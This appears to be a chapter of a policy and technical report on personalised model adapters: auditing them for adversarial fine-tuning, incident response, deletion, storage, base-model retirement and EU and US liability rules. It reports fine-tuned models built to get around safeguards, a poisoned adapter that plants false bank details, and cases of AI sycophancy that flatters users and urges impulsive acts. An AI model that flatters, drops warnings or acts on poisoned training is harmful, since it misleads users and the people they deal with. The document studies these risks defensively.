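Before deploying a new adapter, a provider can examine its training data and compare the model's behavior with and without the adapter. Screening each training example separately is the cheapest method, but it misses data that is harmful only in combination or is disguised. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight fine-tuned models that attackers could use to get around safeguards. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the models' training datasets. In the dataset with hidden harmful data, the examples it flagged were not the harmful ones.

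Egler and colleagues used an AI agent for this instead. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, test the model with the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to a suspected attack, for example by adding a phrase from the training data that seemed to trigger bad behavior. It then gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10.

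The researchers ran 20 audits of each harmful model and of five harmless ones. They chose score thresholds that limited false alarms to 1%.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected | Does it read the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | No |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | No |
| Training data | 23.1% | Yes |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | Yes |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | Yes |
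| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% | Yes |

These figures are less precise than they look because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single mistake. One combination of tools detected 4.2% of harmful models at that rate and 59.5% at a rate of 5%. Some of the false alarms were also reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Bach and Kaplan found.

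A basic audit, using the training data and questions to both models, cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 average for a fine-tuning job in the study. But that is about half the price of the $2 adapter update assumed earlier. Auditing each user's adapter once a month would cost $1 per user per month, and auditing it every day would cost $30, more than a typical subscription.

Suppose 100 of the million adapters are harmful. At the rates in the table, a basic audit would find about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The full set of tools would find about 56 with the same number of false alarms, but it would cost more. Egler and colleagues did better by running ten basic audits of each model and having another agent review them. This method detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, though the test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. It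 would also cost more than $10 per adapter.

Tsatsos describes crosscoders, which compare two models in more detail. A crosscoder learns one set of features for a base model and its chat version, and can show which features are new in the chat version. Training one for every user would presumably cost far more than training the user's adapter.

All these methods are designed to detect models that are generally harmful or that help people do harm. They would probably miss the poisoned adapter described earlier, in which an attacker posing as a client taught the agency's assistant false bank details. That adapter would still refuse to help with weapons, and nothing in its training data would look more suspicious than an ordinary email about an invoice.

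### Inspection and privacy

The most effective audits examine the training data, which for a personal adapter is someone's correspondence. The agency's data would include contracts and court documents from clients who never agreed to let an AI company inspect them. Without access to the training data, Egler's agent could detect at most 19.4% of harmful models, compared with 56.2% when it had every tool. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent detected 0.6% with the standard benchmark and 18.1% with the training data alone.

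With an AI agent, employees don't have to read all the data, but they can still see some of it. Egler and colleagues had a model summarize large datasets and told it to copy out suspicious examples in full so that the agent could use them in further tests. A report on the agency's adapter could therefore quote the murder trial at length. The provider could have the agent report only a score, but then a reviewer would have little besides that score to help sort through 10,000 false alarms.

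Deleting the training data once the adapter is finished would protect the owner better, but it would also remove the evidence that was most useful in these tests. A later audit would have to rely on the adapter's behavior. Readable memory notes create a similar conflict, since they make a bad instruction easy to find but may also describe the user's health or her clients' debts.

Probes reveal less because a provider can record a score for each request and discard the text. However, Duan found that fine-tuning damaged probes for personal information more often than any other kind, so they may be unreliable for detecting such information without having anyone read it.

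The owner could avoid inspection altogether by keeping both the adapter and the base model on her laptop. The provider would then see neither her clients' documents nor any sign that the adapter had gone wrong, so she would have to do the monitoring herself.

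## Incident response: finding, fixing and withdrawing faulty variants

When something goes wrong with a model, its provider has to detect the fault, reproduce it, find out who is affected, contain it, repair it and confirm that the repair worked. OpenAI had to do all this in April 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. Those users shared one set of weights, so OpenAI could restore an earlier version for all of them in about a day.

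### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

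An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.50. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes flattering replies more likely.

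OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

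By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, it lasted roughly five days in a product that 500 million people used each week.

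OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Neither account mentions cleaning up those memories. If ChatGPT had saved a memory that week describing a user's plan to quit a job as brilliant, that memory would presumably still have been available to the restored model.

### The same steps with a variant for each user

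| Step | Shared frozen weights | A variant for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The fault appears in everyone's traffic | One user's traffic may be the only evidence |
| Reproduce | Load the released version and the user's context | Also load that user's adapter as it was on that day |
| Find who is affected | Everyone who used the version | Search the training records of every variant |
| Contain | Change the system prompt or restore the last version | Switch off one adapter, or all of them |
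| Repair | Train and release one new version | Restore or retrain each faulty adapter |
| Confirm | Test one model | Test each repaired adapter |

A provider might want each variant to roll back automatically when its performance drops. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this on robot systems, deliberately damaging three updates in each of four runs. The system restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below its recent median. It caught all three bad updates in each of three runs but none in the fourth, where the drops stayed under 15%. Checking each update before deployment rejected all twelve. Checking beforehand is better where a good test exists, but a personal adapter may have only a handful of test examples.

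To reproduce a fault, the provider needs more than the model's weights. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's learning often includes changes to its prompts, tool descriptions, memory policies and searchable documents, so developers should keep versions of all of them. Outsiders can lose the ability to reproduce a fault even when all users share one model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI never offered developers a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used.

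Finding the affected users could be the hardest step. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email with false bank details to 200 small businesses, and their assistants train on it. The provider would have to search the training data behind a million adapters for that email. If it had deleted the data to protect users' privacy, it might never find all 200.

Switching off a user's adapter is quick, but the user loses what the adapter had learned. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss when they replaced personal adapters with a general one on a newer base model. Accuracy at choosing movie tags fell by 12.1 points in one case and 15.4 in another.

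Rolling back a variant does not undo a payment that the agency's assistant has already sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling an update and controlling them more strictly. This advice applies to any agent, but it matters more for variants because their faults may go unnoticed for longer.

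A small repair can make a model worse. The system in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) added 17 training examples to fix two remaining errors in a fine-tuned model. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system restored the earlier version.

### A million adapters trained on approval

Suppose that in April 2025 each of a million users had an adapter that updated daily, and each update rewarded replies the user had approved. ChatGPT would not have become sycophantic on a single release date. One user's adapter might have started flattering him in January and another's in March. A third user who disliked praise might have trained hers to be blunt.

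There is some evidence that training a model to have a pleasant manner makes it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models gave more wrong answers when users had stated a belief. The users who approved most often might therefore get the most sycophantic adapters, and would be the least likely to complain.

If 5% of the adapters had become seriously sycophantic, testing a few thousand at random would soon reveal the problem. Finding the 50,000 faulty ones would require testing every adapter. Suppose the provider asks each adapter 100 questions that contain a false claim, and a healthy adapter agrees with 10% of them while a faulty one agrees with 30%. If the provider flags any adapter that agrees at least 20 times, it will miss about 450 faulty adapters and wrongly flag about 1,900 healthy ones. At the earlier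 price of 28 cents per million tokens, and with 800 tokens per reply, the replies would cost about $22,400.

That is affordable, but the test reliably detects only large changes. An adapter whose rate had risen from 10% to 15% would have about a one in ten chance of being flagged. The questions must also distinguish flattery from justified agreement. SycoDrift, a benchmark in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. It gives every model the same context, so testers can compare a variant directly with its base model or an earlier version of itself.

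The provider could contain the fault at least as quickly as OpenAI did. It could add an instruction against flattery to the shared system prompt, although adapters trained on approval might not follow it as well as the base model would. It could also switch off every adapter and let people use the base model with their notes until it finished the repairs.

Recovery would take much longer because the adapters have no common good version to return to. If the provider had saved each adapter every day for six months, it could find the last good copy by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. Eight rounds would narrow 180 copies to one, at about 18 cents per adapter, or $9,000 for 50,000 adapters. The search would work only if each adapter stayed faulty once it became faulty and the test was reliable enough to identify the change.

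The translation agency's last good copy might be from early February. Restoring it would remove the flattery along with everything else the adapter had learned since, including how to address two new clients. The provider could recover some of the useful learning by retraining the February copy on the owner's edits but not her approvals. Retraining the faulty adapters this way would cost about $100,000 at the $2 per training run assumed earlier.

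If approval had been part of the training from the start, even the oldest copies might be slightly sycophantic, and the provider might decide to retrain all one million. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, put the retraining time for one business adapter at about four GPU-hours. At that rate, retraining a million would take 4 million GPU-hours, or nearly 17 days on 10,000 GPUs, and would cost $8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Personal adapters should train faster because they usually have less data, but the work would still be hard to finish in OpenAI's 24 hours.

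### Would repairing the base model repair the variants?

Suppose the provider fixes a fault by changing the base weights from W to W + Δ. A user with an adapter then gets

y = x(W + Δ) + xAB.

If the fault was in the base model, the repair Δ may remove it for everyone. If the adapter learned the fault, it is in the adapter's weights AB, which the repair doesn't change. The adapter may also have learned to compensate for a fault in the base model. An owner who had spent months correcting a flattering assistant might find it rude once the base model stopped flattering, because the adapter would still be correcting for the flattery.

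Existing adapters also tend to fit a changed base less well. Chen, Ni and colleagues copied personal adapters to an updated model with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, 18 of 19 users got worse results, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. Xu's team found that after a base update, old adapters did worse than on the original base but still better than no adapter. Their method combines the old adapter with information about how the base has changed, then trains the result further. This reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested, but each adapter still needs its own training run.

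Two other methods avoid the training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) extracts a correction from a base model once and attaches it to any fine-tuned model built on that base. The provider can later remove the correction without retraining. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses a formula to shrink the parts of each adapter that interfere with the base model's safety training. In tests with harmful training data, this greatly reduced successful attacks and kept most of the adapter's gains.

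Methods like the one in *CSULoRA*, which rely on an estimate of the safety directions in the weights, would be very useful for restoring refusals across a million adapters. It is less clear that they would fix sycophancy, which may involve different directions. *CSULoRA* acknowledges that its estimate may be incomplete or mixed up with other learning, so the method might also remove some of an adapter's useful behavior.

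### When a fault stays private

A fault in one adapter harms one user and perhaps the people she deals with, whereas the April update could reach 500 million people because they all shared the same weights. A provider can also suspend one suspect adapter without affecting other users, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a shared model.

Having more variants doesn't reduce the average number of people affected by faults. Suppose there are a million users and any update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. If they all share one model, a faulty update affects all of them, so the average is 10,000 people per update. If each user has a separate adapter, about 10,000 people are affected each time the adapters are updated.

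The total harm depends on how long faults last. If OpenAI's five days is typical of a shared fault and a private one lasts two months, the shared model causes an average of 50,000 days of faulty service per update and the private adapters cause 600,000. Private faults would be much shorter if owners noticed them immediately, as they might with a wrong sign-off. If a shared fault could let an attacker take control of every assistant at once, 10,000 separate faults would be far better.

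This protection disappears when variants fail for the same reason. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the "Nerdy" personality, an option for users who wanted a more playful assistant. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

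OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. Some of the model's replies then became training data, which may have reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

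Separate adapters would have kept a goblin habit learned from one user out of other users' weights. But if the provider had trained all the adapters with the same reward, a million of them could have picked up the habit independently, and suspending one would have achieved little. A fault in the base model would also affect every adapter. Memories can spread a fault when they are copied between products. If the agency's owner exports her assistant's notes to another company's product before anyone notices the false bank details, correcting the first assistant will not correct the second.

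### Deleting what a variant has learned

One person's information is easier to remove from an adapter than from shared weights. Developers call removal from shared weights unlearning, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. According to *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026), the classical methods require a lot of computation when deletion requests keep arriving. Storing each removal as a small adapter requires less computation, but merging many of these adapters can damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

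If one user in 1,000 left each month, a provider with a million users would receive 1,000 deletion requests. Deleting those users' adapters takes moments and doesn't change anyone else's model.

The deletion is complete only if nothing else was built from the adapter or trained on its output or data. MTA, a personalization method described earlier, builds a new user's adapter partly from those of similar people, so one person's habits can remain in another's adapter after the deletion. *Heirloom* trains an adapter for a new base model to imitate the old personal one. This lets a phone discard the user's original choices before an upgrade, but the new adapter can still pick up what the old one learned from them.

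Frozen shared weights with a memory feature avoid most of this problem, provided the company doesn't train later models on the user's chats.

### What a provider would have to save

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* says developers should test rollback in advance. It lists what a recovery may require, including the earlier configuration, tool versions, feature settings, request-routing rules, and a snapshot of memory if the update changed it. For personal adapters, the provider would also need the old adapters, the exact base model each one ran on, the training recipe, and a log of the examples and test results behind every update.

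Suppose a million users each have a 1.05 GB adapter for Llama 3 70B. The provider keeps 17 copies of each adapter (seven daily, four weekly and six monthly) and six months of text records. Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, as before.

| Record | Amount per user | Total for a million users | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 adapter copies | 17.9 GB | 17.9 PB | $357,000 |
| Messages, edits and approvals, 20 KB a day | 3.6 MB | 3.6 TB | $72 |
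| Daily copies of 10 KB of notes | 1.8 MB | 1.8 TB | $36 |
| Versions, settings and test results, 5 KB a day | 0.9 MB | 0.9 TB | $18 |
| Two versions of the base model | Shared | 280 GB | $6 |

The adapters account for nearly all of the cost, at about 36 cents per user per month. Keeping daily copies for six months would raise that to $3.78, but saving them less often means a user could lose up to a month of learning in a rollback. The phone-sized model in *Heirloom* has much smaller adapters, at 35 MB each, and storing 17 copies of one would cost about 1.2 cents a month. Storing 17 versions of a shared 70-billion-parameter model would cost $48 a month in total for all one million users.

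Keeping old adapters for rollback makes information harder to delete. When the agency's owner asks her assistant to forget a client's debts, the information may still be in 17 older adapters, and restoring any of them would bring it back. The provider could delete those adapters and lose the ability to roll back, or retrain them without that client's data. If the assistant's adaptations were stored as written notes instead, the provider could remove the same line from every saved copy.

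### Retiring a base model that variants depend on

An old adapter also needs its old base model, so every variant in use is a reason to keep that model running. An eight-GPU server at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $11,500 a month. That is about one cent per user if a million people share it, but $11.50 per user if only 1,000 still depend on the old base.

OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base model. It was more lenient in 2023, when it announced the retirement of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but exempted the models that customers had fine-tuned from it. The base version shut down in September 2024, and OpenAI later set October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models. Microsoft still allows extra time, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Microsoft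 lets fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 run for a year after training on that model ends.

The strict rule makes it easier to withdraw a faulty model, but all its variants stop working on the same day. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave customers three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its usual minimum for such models is six months. Digital Matters points out that customers will then have no OpenAI base model on which to retrain. Someone using plain GPT-4o can switch to its replacement, while a company with a fine-tuned version loses the work it put into that version. The more customers in that position, the more pressure a provider will face to delay a withdrawal. However, OpenAI reserves the right to shorten the notice when safety requires it.

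Users may resist losing a model even when it has no personal weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring it back. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

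*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts about the first removal of GPT-4o. Other users had practical reasons, such as work that depended on the model. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that some people wanted to keep GPT-4o because they doubted that its replacements were adequate. Some of the attachment may be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A user with a sycophantic personal adapter might not agree that it was faulty.

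Some people have tried to put GPT-4o beyond OpenAI's control. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on attempts to recreate it before the February retirement. In October, a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the weights as an archive, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Casper and colleagues contrast the April 2025 rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI did publish and which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies. A developer would likewise have no reliable way to recall an adapter and base model from the agency owner's laptop. The developer could publish a repaired version, but she would have to choose to install it.

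## Accountability: who answers for a user's variant

If the agency's owner kept running the faulty version and it did some damage, people would want to know what had caused the harmful output and who was responsible. Finding the cause, or attribution, is a technical job, and it doesn't always settle who is legally responsible.

Suppose the translation agency's assistant has spent a year adapting to the agency's owner. The company that runs it trains her adapter every night on the drafts she approves, and the assistant also keeps notes. She has often cut warnings from its drafts. A new client sends her a contract that makes the agency liable for any loss from a mistranslation, without limit. She asks whether it is safe to sign, and the assistant replies that the terms are standard. Eight months later, a mistranslated clause costs the agency €60,000.

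### Tracing the advice

The bad advice could have several causes. The base model may be weak on contracts, the adapter may have learned to leave out warnings, or one of the notes might be "keep legal points short". Qiu (2026) argues in *Context Scaling* that incident records should link a harmful decision to whatever came before it, such as a retrieved passage, a tool's output, a memory entry, a policy change or a model update. Qiu also wants companies to keep versions of memories and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and to make rollbacks of stored text auditable separately from rollbacks of weights.

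*Context Scaling*, a position paper that reports no experiments, describes four ways information can fail to help a model. Suppose the owner's lawyer once emailed her a warning against unlimited liability. The assistant may miss the warning because it has no access to the email, a summary dropped the warning, a search didn't find the email, or the model read the warning but failed to use it. Qiu attributes the first three failures mainly to the software around the model and the last mainly to the model. The boundary isn't sharp, because the way software presents a passage affects how well a model uses it.

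To measure how much one item in the context mattered, Qiu replaces it, keeps everything else the same and compares the results:

ΔU = E[U | c] − E[U | c without item i].

Here c is the context, U is a score for the outcome, and E is the average over many runs. Investigators could treat the adapter the same way by switching it off. The table gives invented results for the contract question, with 100 replays of each combination.

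| Note about legal points | Adapter | Replies without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 90 |
| Removed | On | 40 |
| Present | Off | 30 |
| Removed | Off | 5 |

The note accounts for 50 of the missing warnings if the adapter is on, but only 25 if it is off. Qiu suggests averaging each cause's effect over the orders in which the causes could be added, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. This assigns 37.5 to the note and 47.5 to the adapter, which add up to the difference between 5 and 90. At the earlier price of 28 cents per million tokens, writing the 400 replies would cost about 9 cents.

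The replays are informative only if the investigators can restore the weights, adapter, prompts, notes, searchable documents and search settings as they were on the day of the advice. They also need the text that each tool returned, because a web search repeated eight months later will find different pages. If the assistant had since deleted the note, the investigators would see only the second and fourth rows of the table and would blame the adapter for everything. Even with a complete record, they could show only that the adapter made bad advice more likely, because the assistant sometimes left out the warning even without the adapter.

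The storage plan described earlier keeps 17 copies of each adapter but goes back only six months, so the adapter that produced this advice would be gone. Keeping every nightly copy for three years would cost about $23 per user per month, more than a typical subscription. The company could keep the training log and rebuild the adapter, but the rebuilt version might behave differently, and the log would contain years of private correspondence. With frozen shared weights, three years of daily copies of the notes would take up about 11 MB and cost almost nothing to store.

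Even if the records survive and the adapter turns out to be the main cause, the replays can't show how to divide responsibility between the owner and the company. The adapter learned from the owner's approvals to omit warnings, but the company decided to train on approvals and how to test the result.

### When does an adapter create a new provider?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider". For a general-purpose model such as Llama or GPT, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified one. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission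 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of such a change. A modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

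For a dense language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

The owner's messages, edits and approvals come to about 20 KB a day by the earlier estimate, or roughly 5,000 tokens a day and 1.8 million a year. By the same formula, training on all of them ten times would take 6 × 70 billion × 18 million, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁸, operations. This is about 280,000 times below the threshold, and the actual number of operations is lower because adapter training skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights.

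A customer who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still more than 4,000 times what the owner's adapter took. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

A company that trains adapters for a million such customers would use about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in total, more than three times the threshold. Each adapter probably counts alone, because the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and give no rule for adding up separate adapters. If the company merged the adapters into a single model, the Commission would expect it to count the compute used to produce all the merged weights.

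Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to safety, since even a few training examples can weaken a model's safety behavior. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and admits that few modifications may reach the threshold today. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle still treat a small but dangerous adapter as a significant change. It seems unlikely to do so for one translation agency.

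### Who trains the adapter?

The threshold doesn't apply if the original provider trains the adapter. Under the guidelines, any further training by that provider or on its behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the draft, notes that the final version makes this limit explicit.

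A lab that trains a million personal adapters for its own model remains the provider and must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the lab must also keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission allows the lab to combine continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. The random testing of variants described earlier could fit this approach, which doesn't obviously require the lab to test every adapter.

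If the owner instead downloads Llama and trains the same adapter on her laptop, she is a downstream modifier far below the threshold, so she doesn't become a provider. Meta remains the provider of the original model but has no control over how she adapts it. Her adapter adds no duties for anyone, even if it is identical to the one covered by a lab's continuing duties. This makes some sense, since the owner can hardly run a safety program, but it means that a harmful adapter may have no provider responsible for it as a model.

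Fine-tuning through a lab's online service falls between these cases. The customer supplies the examples and starts the training, while the lab runs it and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case but says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests the lab would often count as the modifier.

A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification, including documenting the change, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

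### Learning within limits set in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. The agency's assistant is probably not high-risk while it writes letters and sends invoices. If the owner adapted it to choose between translators applying for a job, she might become the provider of a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that in such cases the original provider may also have to help the new one comply, and calls for clearer limits on that duty.

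High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. If every night's learning counted as a substantial modification, a personal assistant of this kind would be unworkable. The European Commission's *Article 43* says that changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and they formed part of the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives the reasoning and describes such learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions.

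The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that "type and model" went on sale. If a year of learning counts as a significant design change, a million variants could each lose the exemption on a different date; otherwise, a variant could change a great deal and remain exempt.

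The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving future changes. In December 2022, Congress allowed it to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

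The FDA's guidance covers both changes made to every device and "local" changes, which can differ between hospitals or patients. A heart monitor could therefore have personal variants. Its plan might let the software adjust to each patient's normal rhythm, but each new version would go into use only if it still detected at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings.

Plans like this work best when a device has a narrow purpose and its results are easy to check. A cardiologist can label a recording, but there is no comparable test of whether an assistant writes as the agency's owner would like. A plan for the assistant could specify what must not change. For example, it might allow any learning about tone and layout but require each adapter to pass a monthly test of refusals and warnings. With 3,000 questions, that test would cost about 67 cents per user by the earlier estimate.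 It could have caught this adapter's habit of leaving out warnings, but only if the company had thought to test for it.

### Reporting incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so this duty will probably have little practical effect before then. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

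The provider must also investigate, and during the investigation it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Nightly training might not break this rule, because it isn't part of an investigation, but it would still change the evidence. A company with personal adapters should therefore copy the variant and pause its learning as soon as someone reports harm. It should also copy the assistant's notes and pause changes to them, since the assistant might otherwise rewrite them the next time the owner uses it.

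*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that authorities can order a recall or withdrawal within seven days of a report. The authorities would have to decide whether the order covered one adapter or all million of them. They may also have trouble identifying the provider of an assistant that several companies built together. Under the draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, the organization using the system, if the deployer can't reach the provider within 24 hours. A small agency could then have to report and investigate an incident without access to the weights that caused it.

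With some exceptions, the Digital Omnibus also makes the European Union's AI Office the sole supervisor under the Act of systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise most others. A lab would therefore usually answer to the AI Office alone for variants of its own assistant. A startup that put the same kind of adapter on another company's model would answer to national authorities, which might treat similar variants differently.

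California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A lab could therefore treat a million adapters as ordinary use of one model, as long as its framework supported that.

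Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers only events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Bad advice to one translation agency falls far short of this. Even a fault that cost each of a million users $900 would be below the financial threshold.

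### Who pays for the damage?

These rules don't determine whether the owner gets her money back. The European Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so someone whose adapter is far below the compute threshold could still have to pay compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence and expressly includes software and AI systems. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable if that behavior causes harm.

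Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defense if the defect came from software, including updates, that was still under their control. A company that trained the owner's adapter every night could hardly defend itself by arguing that the assistant had been safe a year earlier.

Under the new directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it affects the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee. A product's own learning can be a substantial modification, and the recitals then treat the product as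 newly on the market when the change occurs. An assistant released in November 2026 might come under the directive because of what it learned in 2027, though no court has yet ruled on this.

The table gives the likely position for a small adapter in four arrangements.

| Who trains the adapter | Provider under the AI Act guidelines | Probable manufacturer under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, for its own model | The lab, including for the adapter | The lab |
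| A customer, through the lab's service | Often the lab, since it controls the weights | The lab |
| A startup that sells an assistant built on an open model | The original developer, for the base model only | The startup, and perhaps the developer if the base model was defective |
| The owner, on her laptop | The original developer, for the base model only | Perhaps the developer, for defects in the base model |

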